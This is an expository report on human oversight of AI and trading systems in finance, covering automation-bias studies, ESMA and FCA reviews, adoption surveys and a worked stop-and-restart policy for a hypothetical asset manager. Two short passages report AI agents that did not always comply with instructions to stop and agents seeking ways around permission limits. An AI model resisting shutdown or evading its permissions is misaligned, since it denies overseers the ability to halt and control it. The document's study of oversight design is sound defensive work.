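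No published controlled experiment appears to have tested portfolio managers who can override a trading model. An older comparison suggests that needless overrides reduce returns. The Irish Times' *Why thinking by numbers trumps intuition in investing* describes an investment firm that let clients either follow its model or use the model's output at their own discretion. Between May 2009 and April 2011, the model returned 84% and the discretionary investors earned 63%. Clients chose which approach to use, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and in a rising market anyone who hesitated to buy would have fallen behind.

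### Acting in time

In the programming experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. They spent some of the extra time repairing the defect. In the fund's sale, however, the system would sell another 1.5 million shares during five more minutes of careful thought. The oversight that worked best in the experiment would be too slow for a fast trading system unless someone paused the system first.

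Long periods of watching make it harder to react quickly. In driving research, *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions* found that performance on a signal-detection task began to decline after 40 minutes of automated driving. Brain measurements in *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* suggested that drivers supervising the automation may pay less attention after as little as five minutes. The paper proposed future tests of how drivers take over after different lengths of time. Neither result shows how quickly or how well a tired overseer would take control. A trader who checks several screens and answers calls may also be less bored than a driver on an empty road.

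The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites earlier work in which people relied more on algorithms when they had to decide quickly. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that earlier findings on time pressure and automation bias conflict, perhaps because the effect depends on the task. A firm can't assume that an overseer who performs well in an unhurried review will do as well with a queue of alerts.

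A person's reaction is also not enough on its own to ensure that an AI agent stops. In tests, agents have not always complied with instructions to stop, so the method of stopping them should not depend on their cooperation.

### Changes meant to improve oversight

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but they have a poor record. In the pension experiment, half of the savers saw a short rationale with the recommended portfolio, and this did not detectably change how closely they followed the advice. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, but the generic AI still influenced them. FM magazine's *Mitigating algorithm aversion for internal investment decisions* describes research in which an explanation made employees more willing to use an algorithm for decisions about people, but not for other decisions.

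*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations increased over-reliance, and others in which they reduced it because checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. The second result suggests that an execution desk could show its traders the client's instruction next to the broker's count of shares sold, which takes a second to compare, rather than a paragraph on why the system is selling faster, which is hard to check.

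Choosing what to explain may also help. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested a system that adapted the AI-written analysis it showed to people predicting others' incomes. People using the system accepted wrong recommendations less often than a control group (p = 0.028). The result doesn't show whether the benefit lasts once people are used to the display.

There is better support for making people decide before they see the AI's recommendation, which reduces over-reliance according to *Trusting the Tool*. The pension savers also chose a portfolio before receiving advice, which may be one reason they kept so much weight on their own choices, but every participant did so, leaving no comparison group. The method suits a research summary or a client recommendation, but it is impossible for orders that go out at ten a second.

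Another option is for the AI to withhold its less reliable predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and reported that it reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, in which a clinician misses a condition that is present. The equivalent danger on a trading desk is that staff assume nothing is wrong when the system makes no prediction.

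The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-generated labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A firm creates the same bias against correcting errors if its traders can approve an order with one click but must fill in a form to reject it.

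Planting errors and then giving feedback is the most promising of these changes for people who oversee agents. In the programming experiment, participants checked about as often in the second round as in the first, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results more often. The improvement in recognising and fixing defects was statistically significant. However, everyone received feedback, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Participants' confidence hardly changed, so a firm would learn little by asking overseers how sure they feel. Asking how thoroughly they checked is slightly more useful, if the firm compares each answer only with that person's usual rating.

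No published experiment appears to have tested whether confidence scores, fewer alerts or rewards for finding faults improve oversight by investment staff, though there are reasons to try all three. False alarms often cause people to stop using an automated aid, so removing the least informative alerts should help. Confidence scores could direct attention to doubtful cases, but they could also give people an excuse not to check the rest. Paying for good outcomes may do little if people can't tell which of their decisions were good. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had a financial reason to use the AI well and still ignored most of its advice.

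### Green's critique and the reply

Results like these led Ben Green of the University of Michigan to question the whole policy of requiring human oversight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 40 policies and identifies two flaws. The first is that people are unable to do the oversight the policies require. The second is that, by relying on a human check that does not work, the policies legitimise flawed algorithms and leave their underlying problems unsolved. Green wants an agency to show evidence that its proposed oversight works before it adopts the algorithm.

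He wrote about governments, but an investment firm can make the same mistake. Suppose it wants to raise its hard limit on order size and justifies this by having a trader approve each large order. If the trader catches only a quarter of the bad orders, the firm has replaced a reliable control with a weak one, and its records will show that a person approved every large order it sent.

The savings bank's customers provide some evidence for the second flaw. They followed advice more closely when they knew that a banker had worked on it with an AI than when it came from an AI alone. Yang and colleagues found that this was mainly because customers felt more emotional trust, not because they believed the advice was better. The customers gained from following the advice, but a banker's involvement could presumably make poor advice more persuasive too.

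The reply to Green is that many of the failures come from badly designed tasks. A reviewer who sees only the AI's output, has no independent data and learns nothing about past mistakes is likely to fail, but a firm can change all three conditions. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) reports a hiring experiment in which people often overrode the algorithm correctly. The best algorithm for making decisions alone was not the best one for advising a person, so a firm may need to design its system to suit the reviewer.

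*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) also found that human oversight reduced, but did not remove, gender bias in recruitment. When recruiters oversaw the AI's recommendations, a score for gender fairness rose from at most 0.699 to 0.791. That was still below the 0.813 they reached when they searched by hand without the recommendations.

Overseers' authority matters as much as their task. The bankers at the savings bank had the final say, whereas the people interviewed after the Joint Research Centre's experiment were unwilling to challenge their organisation's guidelines, and better software would not change that. Corrêa (2025) gives another argument for oversight, that it can make named people accountable. But holding a trader accountable for faults that the screen conceals assigns blame without making the system safer.

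Green's argument is strongest against firms that count a human reviewer as a safeguard without measuring what the reviewer catches. It is weaker where a firm can show that its reviewers catch faults, though even then the review may come too late. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that checking an agent's outputs does not reliably catch its errors and that people need to supervise it while it works.

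### From the laboratory to the trading desk

Most of these experiments give one person a short task. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial verification tasks, and that research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning. The results could plausibly be too pessimistic or too optimistic about oversight on a trading desk.

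Experts may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared experiments that found automation bias with some that did not. Many of the experiments that found it used online workers who had no stake in the task and knew little about it. Among seven studies that gave domain experts tasks similar to their own work, three found much weaker evidence of automation bias and four found none. A trader who knows the market and could lose a bonus may check a system's output more carefully than a student in a laboratory. One participant in the programming experiment said that the tasks felt low-stakes and did not deserve as much effort.

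High stakes don't guarantee careful oversight, though, as the Citigroup trader who overrode the warnings showed. They also affect people partly by making them fear blame, and a trader may fear being blamed for stopping a system needlessly more than for missing a fault.

The main reason to expect worse results in practice is that real faults are rare. In the programming experiment, four of every six tasks contained a defect, and at least one participant began to suspect a trap. If a desk received 400 alerts a day and one in 2,000 was a real fault, the overseer would see a real fault about once a week, after some 2,000 false alarms. If a single correct task is enough to dull people's attention, as the small comparison in that experiment suggests, a week of false alarms could dull it much more.

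A trading desk has safeguards that the laboratory experiments left out. Someone in the risk function may notice what the trader misses, automatic limits work even when people are tired, and the trader can ask experienced colleagues for help. These safeguards protect less than they seem to if everyone relies on the same data feed, or if each person assumes that another has checked.

A firm therefore can't use a catch rate from these experiments in its policy, and it can't quickly get one from its ordinary records either. A desk that has five real faults a year would need seven years to accumulate the 35 that the programmers faced in their second round. If its overseers caught half of those faults, the firm would know their true catch rate only to within about 16 percentage points either way.

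## What supervisory reviews and surveys show

A single firm has too few real faults to learn much from, but a supervisor can compare many firms. European and British authorities have compared firms' controls on trading algorithms, and several organisations have surveyed how much freedom firms give their AI systems.

### ESMA's review of pre-trade controls

Pre-trade controls are the limits and blocks that check an order before it leaves the firm. After the flash crash of May 2022, to which Citigroup's mistaken order contributed, ESMA and the EU's national supervisors began reviewing these controls by sending questionnaires to a sample of firms that trade by algorithm. ESMA (2024) then announced a common supervisory action for 2024, in which national supervisors examine the same subject in a coordinated way.

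Later accounts give different dates for the action. CMS places it in 2022, perhaps because the crash happened that year. Linklaters' *MiFID II* gives 2024, which matches ESMA's announcement.

The supervisors looked at how firms chose the limits for their controls and how they used hard and soft blocks. They also looked at credit and risk limits, monitoring, governance, and trading that firms had outsourced to countries outside the EU. ESMA reported the outcome on 2 July 2025. Most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading and risk management, but their practices were "often divergent and not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025). ESMA's announcement and its 2026 briefing don't give the number of firms examined, the limits they used or how often traders overrode them.

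The briefing, which the Dutch markets regulator AFM also publishes, gives some clues about where firms' practices diverged. ESMA's warnings about blocks that a trading desk can lift and about split orders suggest that some firms had been calling such blocks hard or checking only the smaller orders. ESMA also warns against leaving calibration entirely to a supplier, and accepts that some firms let individual traders set their own soft blocks, provided that the firm trains them to do so. These passages probably reflect what supervisors saw, but ESMA could have written any of them after seeing one bad case.

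Calibration matters because a firm can have a limit that is too high to catch mistakes. Suppose the largest legitimate order a desk sends in a year is €40 million. One firm sets its hard block at €50 million and another at €4 billion. Both can tell a supervisor that they have a hard block on order value, but if a €40 million order were mistakenly entered at 10 times its intended size, only the second firm would let it through. ESMA therefore expects firms to justify their limits with quantitative data.

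### The FCA's review of 10 trading firms

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covers 10 proprietary traders of different sizes. FCA staff read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, then requested data and met firms to discuss particular areas. The published findings refer to "some", "many" or "most" firms without giving numbers, so "some" could mean two firms or five.

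All 10 firms the FCA reviewed had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran them on an internal server, so an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the FCA had picked the firms at random, the result would be consistent with up to about a quarter of all such firms having inadequate controls.

The FCA also found weaknesses in how firms assigned responsibility for the controls. Some firms had not documented who owned a control, or their list of algorithms did not name the people approved to operate each one. Some compliance staff poorly understood how the controls worked. Gaps like these slow decisions in an emergency, because a risk manager who sees a faulty algorithm must first find out who runs it.

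Firms also differed in how they tested algorithms in simulated markets. Some invented stressful scenarios, some replayed past turbulent periods, and some did both. The better firms added new episodes of market stress soon after they happened. At weaker firms, the tests were unsophisticated, covered few scenarios or lacked written procedures. Firms that used algorithms from a supplier relied on the supplier's simulations, and some did not understand well how the supplier had developed the algorithms.

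The firms released new algorithms slowly, and some began with small pilot trades that staff watched closely. Pilots catch many faults but can miss one that affects only part of a system. At Knight Capital, a pilot that used only the seven correctly updated servers would have missed the fault on the eighth.

The FCA found that at some firms a few people were handling a large volume of market abuse alerts, which put them under significant pressure. These alerts flag possible manipulation, and staff can investigate them after the trades, so the finding doesn't show that firms have too few people watching for runaway systems. The FCA did not publish the number of alerts per person or the time taken to close them.

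The review does not mention kill functionality, even though firms must have it and should have covered it in the self-assessments that the FCA read. The FCA may have found nothing worth reporting, or it may not have looked closely. The review does not discuss AI either.

The FCA gave every firm individual feedback. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA's reply to a freedom of information request, reports that it also asked two firms for attestations, which are formal statements that a firm has made or will make specified improvements.

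### The FCA's observations on AI

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (October 2026) gives examples of good and poor practice. It draws on supervisory work, contact with the industry and the FCA's AI Lab, where firms can test AI systems with the regulator's support. Firms apply to join the lab, so those that take part may be more careful or more confident than other firms.

The FCA found that some firms had deployed AI before deciding who was responsible for it. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that when risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision. Adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that some firms also did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. For example, a summariser that gains permission to draft orders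 might still get only an occasional check of its prose.

### How much AI runs without approval in the UK

The Bank of England and the FCA have surveyed British financial firms about AI four times. They published their third survey on 21 November 2024 (techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption*, 2024). Of the 118 firms it covered, 75% used AI, and nearly half of those only partly understood the AI they used (Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*).

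In that survey, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that 24% of the uses with automated decisions were semi-autonomous, which would be about 13% of all uses. A semi-autonomous system makes a range of decisions by itself but needs a person for critical or ambiguous ones.

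Each use counts once in these percentages, whether the system makes 10 decisions a day or a million, so the 2% could account for a large or a tiny share of all automated decisions.

The fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), was published on 26 October 2026. Of its 196 respondents, 86% used AI. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the questions and the mix of respondents had changed since 2024, and that most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey.

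Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed AI agents. Most of the agents recommended actions, while people made the decisions and carried them out. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that only 2% of respondents had deployed agents with broad autonomy, and that fewer than 10% were using or planning to use agents to execute trades, make payments or approve outcomes for customers.

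The 2% figures for full autonomy in the two surveys aren't directly comparable, because the 2024 figure is a share of AI uses and the 2026 figure is a share of firms. The 2026 figure represents about two of 105 firms and doesn't show how large they are or how many agents they run. Size could matter a great deal, since the top 10 respondents accounted for 62% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material.

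Large trading firms appear to be cautious as well. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the *Financial Times*. Báo Mới's *AI trong ngành tài chính*, a Vietnamese article, reports that Ron Minsky, a technology chief at the trading firm Jane Street, sees a serious security problem in agents that look for ways around their permission limits.

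AI can influence trades that nobody approves. ESMA's briefing notes that some firms use advanced AI to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms then act on, often with no human intervention. Such a firm could truthfully say that it has no AI agents executing trades, even though its AI determines much of what it buys and sells.

The survey also doesn't measure how carefully people review what agents recommend. In the programming experiment, reviewers initially fixed only 28% of the silent defects. If an agent's recommendations have similar defects and busy staff review them, many of the defects could go uncorrected even when the firm describes the arrangement as fully under human control.

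Firms also depend on suppliers for 53% of their highly material AI systems. Only 24% of respondents said they understood suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances, 凤凰网 reports. The FCA similarly found that trading firms left the simulation of bought-in algorithms to the supplier. Báo Mới adds that firms had the fewest controls for customer and market conduct, which includes treating clients fairly and preventing manipulation.

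### Surveys beyond the UK

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is 58% of all the firms surveyed, compared with 2% in the British survey. The surveys may have covered different kinds of firms, but the definition of autonomy probably matters more. An agent that can search a database without asking has some autonomy, while "broad autonomy" suggests an agent that can pursue a task to the end. Supervisors would get more comparable answers by asking firms which actions an agent can complete without approval.

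The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed firms and regulators worldwide for its *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*. The survey found that 81% of firms were adopting AI at some level and 40% had reached an advanced stage, compared with 20% of regulators. Many supervisors may therefore have to examine kinds of AI systems that they have little experience of using.

Financial technology companies were ahead of established firms, so the 40% depends partly on how many of each responded. If 55% of the technology companies and 25% of the established firms were at an advanced stage, a sample split evenly between them would give 40%. If technology companies made up only a quarter of the sample, the figure would be about 33%. Neither figure would be a good estimate for a particular group such as asset managers.

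The most direct survey evidence on stopping AI comes from banks. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft. Among the banks, 42% lacked defined kill switches for AI models that crossed preset boundaries, and only 19% monitored in real time for model drift, a gradual change in a model's behaviour or accuracy. 92% had at least one large language model developed or running outside the bank's formal governance. A kill switch may be of little use for such a model if the staff responsible for stopping it don't know it exists.

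SAS and Microsoft sell AI products and services to banks, and SAS has a commercial interest in showing that banks need better governance. The survey was about credit and risk decisions, where a bank may have hours to respond. It gives no reliable estimate of how many brokers or proprietary traders lack a kill switch.

### A statement, an inspection and proof

Staff who say that their firm has a control may be honest but wrong. At Citigroup, staff could have said in good faith that the firm monitored for repeated orders, and an examiner could have confirmed this by reading the check's specification. Only trying to set off the alert would have shown that a software bug had disabled it.

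| Control | What the firm might say | What an examiner might see | What would be proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill functionality | "We can cancel all our orders at once" | The written policy, the button and the list of people who may use it | Every open order cancelled at every venue during heavy trading, in a measured time |
| Hard block | "Traders can't exceed the limit" | The limit in the live system and the record of changes to it | The system rejects an excessive order, even when a price feed is down |
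| Human approval | "A person approves every recommendation" | Names and times in the approval log | Reviewers catch a known share of planted errors without blocking too many good recommendations |

Evidence that a control works also goes out of date. A kill switch that worked in March may miss orders that the firm began sending to a new exchange in April.

The surveys rest on what firms said about themselves. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports results anonymously, so firms had less reason to exaggerate their controls to the public, but they were still answering their own regulators. The FCA's review of trading firms provides stronger evidence because its staff read the documents behind each firm's conclusions and questioned the firms. However, the review doesn't describe FCA staff watching anyone operate a control. The FCA concluded that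 self-assessments had improved since its 2018 review, but better paperwork doesn't necessarily mean that firms stop faulty systems sooner, and an attestation makes someone accountable for a claim without testing whether it is true.

The 2026 British survey asked whether firms had tested their plans for leaving their cloud suppliers. Lewis Silkin reports that only a minority had, although many rated those suppliers as both critical and hard to replace. Supervisors would learn more by asking whether firms have tested their kill switches than by asking whether they have them.

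### The numbers nobody publishes

None of these reviews and surveys reports how long overseers take to stop a faulty system, how often traders override soft blocks, how many emergency drills fail, or how many stops turn out to be unnecessary. Enforcement cases provide some such figures, like the nearly 14 minutes for which Citigroup's algorithm kept selling, but only for single firms during serious failures.

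Some of the data should exist, because ESMA expects firms to count how often each pre-trade control triggers and to use the counts when they review their limits. A national supervisor could collect these counts and publish the range without naming any firm.

A supervisor could hardly judge from the override rate alone, though, how well traders catch errors. Suppose a desk gets 10,000 soft-block warnings a year, of which 20 concern real errors. If the traders catch all 20 and override the other warnings, their override rate is 99.8%. If they catch only 10, it is 99.9%. The supervisor would also need to know how many of the overridden orders were wrong.

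Reports of near-misses could fill part of the gap, because they include successful stops, which enforcement cases leave out. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, set out the regulator's approach in October 2026. According to Legal 500, the FCA confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. If firms record when each fault began, when someone noticed it and when the system stopped, the FCA could compare response times across firms for the first time. Firms that look hardest for near-misses will probably report the most, so a high count could indicate good monitoring.

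## Designing a firm's intervention policy

Firms have to decide who may stop their AI systems without waiting for supervisors to publish response times and override rates. They also have to decide whether a person should approve each of a system's decisions, and regulators, firms and campaigners disagree about that.

### The dispute over approving each decision

Approval makes most sense when a mistake would do far more harm than a delay. Suppose an automated adviser proposes moving a client's €400,000 pension into shares. The client can wait until the next morning, but may never recover from a bad recommendation and probably won't recognise one. Ten minutes of a qualified reviewer's time costs little by comparison. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, replied to the FSB's June draft with *Response to Consultation*, which argues for a "strong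 presumption against full autonomy" when agents act on customers' money. Under that presumption, a firm would have to justify letting such an agent work without approval.

The European Banking Authority has been meeting national authorities to ensure that staff adequately oversee the work banks delegate to AI, including repetitive back-office tasks, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026).

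Many firms doubt that human approval can keep up with AI agents. In late 2025, the Bank of England held three roundtables, one each with smaller and UK-focused banks, global banks, and insurers (Bank of England, 2026). Participants thought that AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted risk management to rely more on testing, monitoring and guardrails around what a whole system does. None of the groups represented asset managers or proprietary traders, but those firms have even less time to approve what their fastest systems do.

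According to the Bank of England, one member of the AI Consortium, the industry group convened by the British authorities, similarly suggested in February that errors may become difficult to detect as firms use more AI. The member also suggested that firms may have to monitor a system's individual components in real time rather than its outputs. In June, members observed that firms widely rely on a human in the loop, although this may not be practical everywhere.

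According to Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, executives at the Bank of England and the FSB think checking generative AI's outputs one at a time is inadequate. They want firms to assign responsibility for the whole process in which firms use the technology.

IOSCO's position is more moderate. In IA talks AI's *IOSCO launch AI supervisory toolkit* (2026), a podcast for British investment managers, IOSCO's director for standards development, Kris Nathanail, said that supervisors would still expect a person somewhere in the chain and a way to shut the AI down. The amount of oversight should depend on where the firm uses the AI and whom the AI could harm, and responsibility stays with the board and senior management.

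Making a senior manager responsible for the whole process gives them a reason to build good controls, but it can't stop a fast system by itself. In the fund's sale, the responsible executive would have heard about the overselling long after the system had sold the whole holding. Stopping the system requires limits and monitoring, which work only if someone has defined a correct sale beforehand.

The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for large financial firms, opposes turning any of these ideas into detailed duties. GFMA (2026) asked the FSB not to let its examples become prescriptive expectations, and to avoid wording that might require human oversight of every use. It argued that for low-risk internal tools, automated controls, alerts and comparisons with other models may work better than manual reviews that add nothing. Its concern about voluntary texts has some basis.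 IOSCO's toolkit is non-binding and non-prescriptive (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026), but ipushpull expects the toolkit's terms to appear in national rulebooks and supervisors' questions within a year or two.

Better Markets replies that a voluntary menu risks validating whatever a firm was already doing. It wants a named senior person to answer for each high-risk use, even when nobody can explain a particular decision, and it doesn't want firms to pass that duty to a supplier.

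Manual approval of every research summary would waste time, as GFMA argues, but a policy that promises only "appropriate oversight" is too vague to test. A firm can avoid both problems by setting its own numerical limits for each activity. If its policy requires a trader to respond within 60 seconds, anyone can check whether the trader did, and regulators don't have to impose the same limit on research desks.

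The firm can require human approval if the action can wait for a review, the reviewer has information that doesn't come from the AI, and reviews catch enough errors to justify their cost. Approval won't make up for bad system design (law-firm article on Mondaq). If any of the three conditions isn't met, the firm should use limits and monitoring instead, or not let the system act.

### The inventory

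A hypothetical asset manager with 120 staff and €8 billion of clients' money uses a research summariser, an execution system like the one in the fund's sale, and an AI adviser that recommends portfolios to savers. Its policy starts with a list of every AI system it uses, because staff can't stop a system they don't know about.

Each entry should cover the whole system. The Bank of England reports that AI Consortium members emphasised this in June because a firm or supplier can update the parts independently. The summariser consists of a language model, written instructions, a database of company documents and software that sends the summaries to analysts. If the firm recorded only the model's name, it could miss a change to any of the other three parts.

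An entry also needs to state the system's owner, supplier and current version, what it can access, who receives its output and how to stop it. A firm that already lists its trading algorithms can add these details to that list. GFMA asked the FSB to make clear that firms may build on such arrangements and needn't create a parallel set for AI.

The list will never be quite complete. Better Markets warns that AI features are spreading through ordinary software and wants firms to search for them continually. Each quarter, the asset manager could compare the list with its software invoices and network records, and ask staff which AI tools they use without punishing them for what they disclose.

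### Risk tiers

The firm next sorts its systems into low, medium and high tiers according to possible harm, speed, difficulty of reversal, autonomy and scale. It should leave human oversight out of this rating, because if planned approvals lowered a system's tier, the firm might test those approvals less and fail to discover that they don't work. Nathanail describes a risk matrix that does include the level of human oversight, which is reasonable for a supervisor judging the risk that remains after oversight.

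The tier starts at the system's rating for possible harm and moves up one if at least two of the other factors are high. No factor moves it down, because if the ratings were averaged, low ratings for speed and scale could offset a high rating for harm even when a single mistake would ruin a client.

The ratings below are illustrative.

| Factor | Counts as high if | Research summariser | Execution system | Client-facing adviser |
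|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | A fault could cost over €1 million before anyone noticed | Medium | High | Medium |
| Speed | Serious harm could occur within minutes | Low | High | Medium |
| Difficulty of reversal | Neither correction nor payment would put it right | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Autonomy | The system can act without approval | Low | High | High |
| Scale | One fault could reach most clients or funds | Medium | Medium | High |
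| Resulting tier | | Medium | High | High |

The harm ratings come from simple estimates. A misleading summary might persuade a fund to buy €5 million of shares that then fall by 4%, a loss of €200,000. If the shares cost €20 each, the execution system would sell €60 million of them in ten minutes at ten orders a second, €56 million more than the fund owned. If the price rose by 2% before the fund bought back the excess, the fund would lose about €1.1 million.

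The adviser assigns portfolios to 30 new clients a day. If a fault lasted eight working days and cost each new client €1,500, the total loss would be €360,000, which is rated medium. The adviser still belongs in the high tier because it can act without approval and one fault could affect most clients.

Technical complexity isn't a factor in this method. AI Consortium members noted that banks often classify generative AI as high-risk under their model rules, which leaves little room to vary the controls. One member questioned whether complexity alone should determine the classification. The summariser may contain the most complex model of the three, but its errors take effect slowly and an analyst can check its summaries against the original documents.

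### Choosing the form of oversight

The summariser produces 300 summaries a day. Approving them all, at three minutes each, would take 15 hours a day. Instead, analysts check any figure they use in a valuation against the company's own report, and a senior analyst examines 20 summaries a week.

For the execution system, a person approves the fund's instruction, including the total number of shares, before trading starts. A trader then monitors the sale while automatic limits apply to every order.

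The adviser's 30 daily recommendations are well suited to individual approval. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes one qualified person five hours a day, and clients can wait a day. The reviewer sees the client's original answers as well as the AI's summary of them. Answers to routine questions, such as how to change an address, don't need approval.

If the service grew to 300 new clients a day, each day's reviews would take 50 hours. The firm could hire more reviewers, or require approval only for recommendations that involve large sums or high-risk assets and check a sample of the rest. The FSB's June draft suggested that firms define when an agent moves from one form of oversight to another, for example when its performance changes. The asset manager might require fewer approvals if reviewers have corrected fewer than 1% of recommendations for six months, and reverse the change if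 the rate rises above 3%. A low correction rate justifies less review only if tests show that the reviewers would have noticed errors.

### Automatic triggers and judgement

A trigger can be automatic if software can measure it reliably, a delay would do more harm than an occasional needless stop, and the resulting action leaves the system in a safe state. Triggers that meet these conditions include too many orders per minute and orders whose total exceeds the client's instruction.

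Other evidence needs a person's judgement. A client may complain that a portfolio feels too risky, or an analyst may notice that summaries have become more optimistic. A supplier may report a fault without knowing which customers it affects. Software could forward these to the right person, but it couldn't easily decide whether they justify shutting down the system.

The two approaches can work together. If the execution system's count of completed sales differs from the broker's, software can pause new orders at once and give the trader a minute to decide whether to cancel the open ones. If the trader doesn't answer, the software cancels them. The policy should state a default like this for every trigger that requires a person's decision, but the default doesn't have to stop the system completely. During a sharp fall in prices, for example, the adviser should stop making recommendations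 but continue to take clients' requests to sell.

Where possible, automatic stops should respond to what the firm's own system is doing rather than to the market as a whole. In the 2010 flash crash, many firms paused when prices moved too far, which left few buyers. A limit based on the client's instruction doesn't make other firms' systems stop at the same moment.

The AI Consortium proposed four steps for AI failures: identify the type of failure, detect it from observable signals, gather the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contain it with controls defined in advance. These steps work well as headings for writing a trigger. In the fund's sale, the failure is overselling, the signal is an excessive order rate, the evidence is the broker's count, and the control cancels open orders. But when a fast system fails, containment needs to come before diagnosis. Knight Capital's staff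 tried to diagnose the fault first, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The execution system's controls therefore contain a failure as soon as the signal appears, and staff diagnose it afterwards.

The firm can set its limits from its own records. The fund's sale normally needs less than one order a minute. If the busiest legitimate minute of the past year had 12 orders, a limit of 30 orders a minute leaves room for an unusually busy day. A system sending ten orders a second would reach that limit in three seconds, after trying to sell 15,000 shares. At most, the firm would have sold €300,000 of shares too quickly, all of them owned by the fund.

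### Authority to stop, and cover for absence

The policy should name the people who may stop each system and state that they need nobody's permission. One sentence is enough: "Anyone on this list may halt the system if they suspect a fault, without first contacting the portfolio manager or establishing the cause." Portfolio managers may dislike this, because a halted sale can miss a good price. Many stops that were justified when made will also turn out to have been unnecessary, so the policy should protect anyone who stops a system in good faith.

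More people should be allowed to stop the system than to restart it. Any trader, risk officer or member of the operations desk can stop the execution system. A separate senior owner answers for its design and results. The FSB's June draft also recommended that the staff who monitor a system after launch should not be those who built it, who may be slow to suspect their own work.

Whenever a high-tier system is running, a firm needs two people who can stop it, one on duty and one as deputy. At Citigroup in 2022, the desk covering the monitoring usually looked after external clients' orders. The deputy needs regular practice and the same screens and access as the person on duty. The firm can also check every 30 minutes that the person on duty is present. If neither that person nor the deputy responds within five minutes, the execution system stops sending new orders.

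### Safe states and communication

The firm records each system's safe state and who checks that the system has reached it. For the execution system, the trader checks with the broker. For the adviser, the policy requires a list of clients with unfinished requests. For the summariser, staff mark recent summaries as suspect and tell every analyst who received one.

The trader calls the broker first, because the broker may be able to stop orders that the firm can't. If mistaken orders have reached the market, someone then contacts the exchange, which may allow only a short time to ask it to cancel bad trades. The next call is to the portfolio manager. Compliance decides whether to notify the supervisor.

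Clients of the adviser mainly need to know whether their own request went through. If the firm says only "Our service is unavailable", a client may not know whether to submit a sale again, and could sell twice by doing so. The firm should instead tell clients which requests it has completed and give them a phone number for urgent sales. It should prepare the wording in advance and have enough staff to answer the calls. China's circuit breakers suggest that the firm should not announce beforehand that a particular fall in prices will suspend sales.

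### Restarting

Pressure to restart a system often comes from whoever loses money while it is off, so that person should not decide alone. After a real or suspected fault, the asset manager requires that:

- staff have matched orders, positions and client requests against outside records
- someone has found the cause, or has removed the part that failed
- the system has passed tests with the exact version, data and settings that it will use
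- two people have approved the restart, at least one of them from outside the business area that uses the system
- the system starts with lower limits and closer monitoring for a set period

The tests matter even if the firm returns to an earlier version, because Knight's staff spread their fault by doing that.

Restarting after a false alarm should be faster. If the broker confirms that the records agree and no limit was exceeded, a trader and a risk officer can restart the execution system within ten minutes. A quick restart also makes people more willing to stop the system. In the earlier example of a €1 million fault, cutting the cost of a needless stop from €20,000 to €2,000 would lower the threshold for stopping from 2% to 0.2%.

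### The worked policy

The table gives the asset manager's main triggers. All the numbers are illustrative, and another firm should replace them with figures from its own systems, clients and staffing.

| System and trigger | Action and response time | Who may stop it | Fallback | Restart approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser: 2 of the 20 sampled summaries contain a material error | The senior analyst decides the same day whether to suspend it | Any analyst | Original company documents | Head of research and a risk officer, after a test on 50 past documents |
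| Execution: 30 orders in a minute, or the next order would exceed the instruction | Software blocks new orders and cancels open ones at once; the trader calls the broker within 2 minutes | Any trader, risk officer or operations staff | The broker's trading desk | Risk manager and head of trading |
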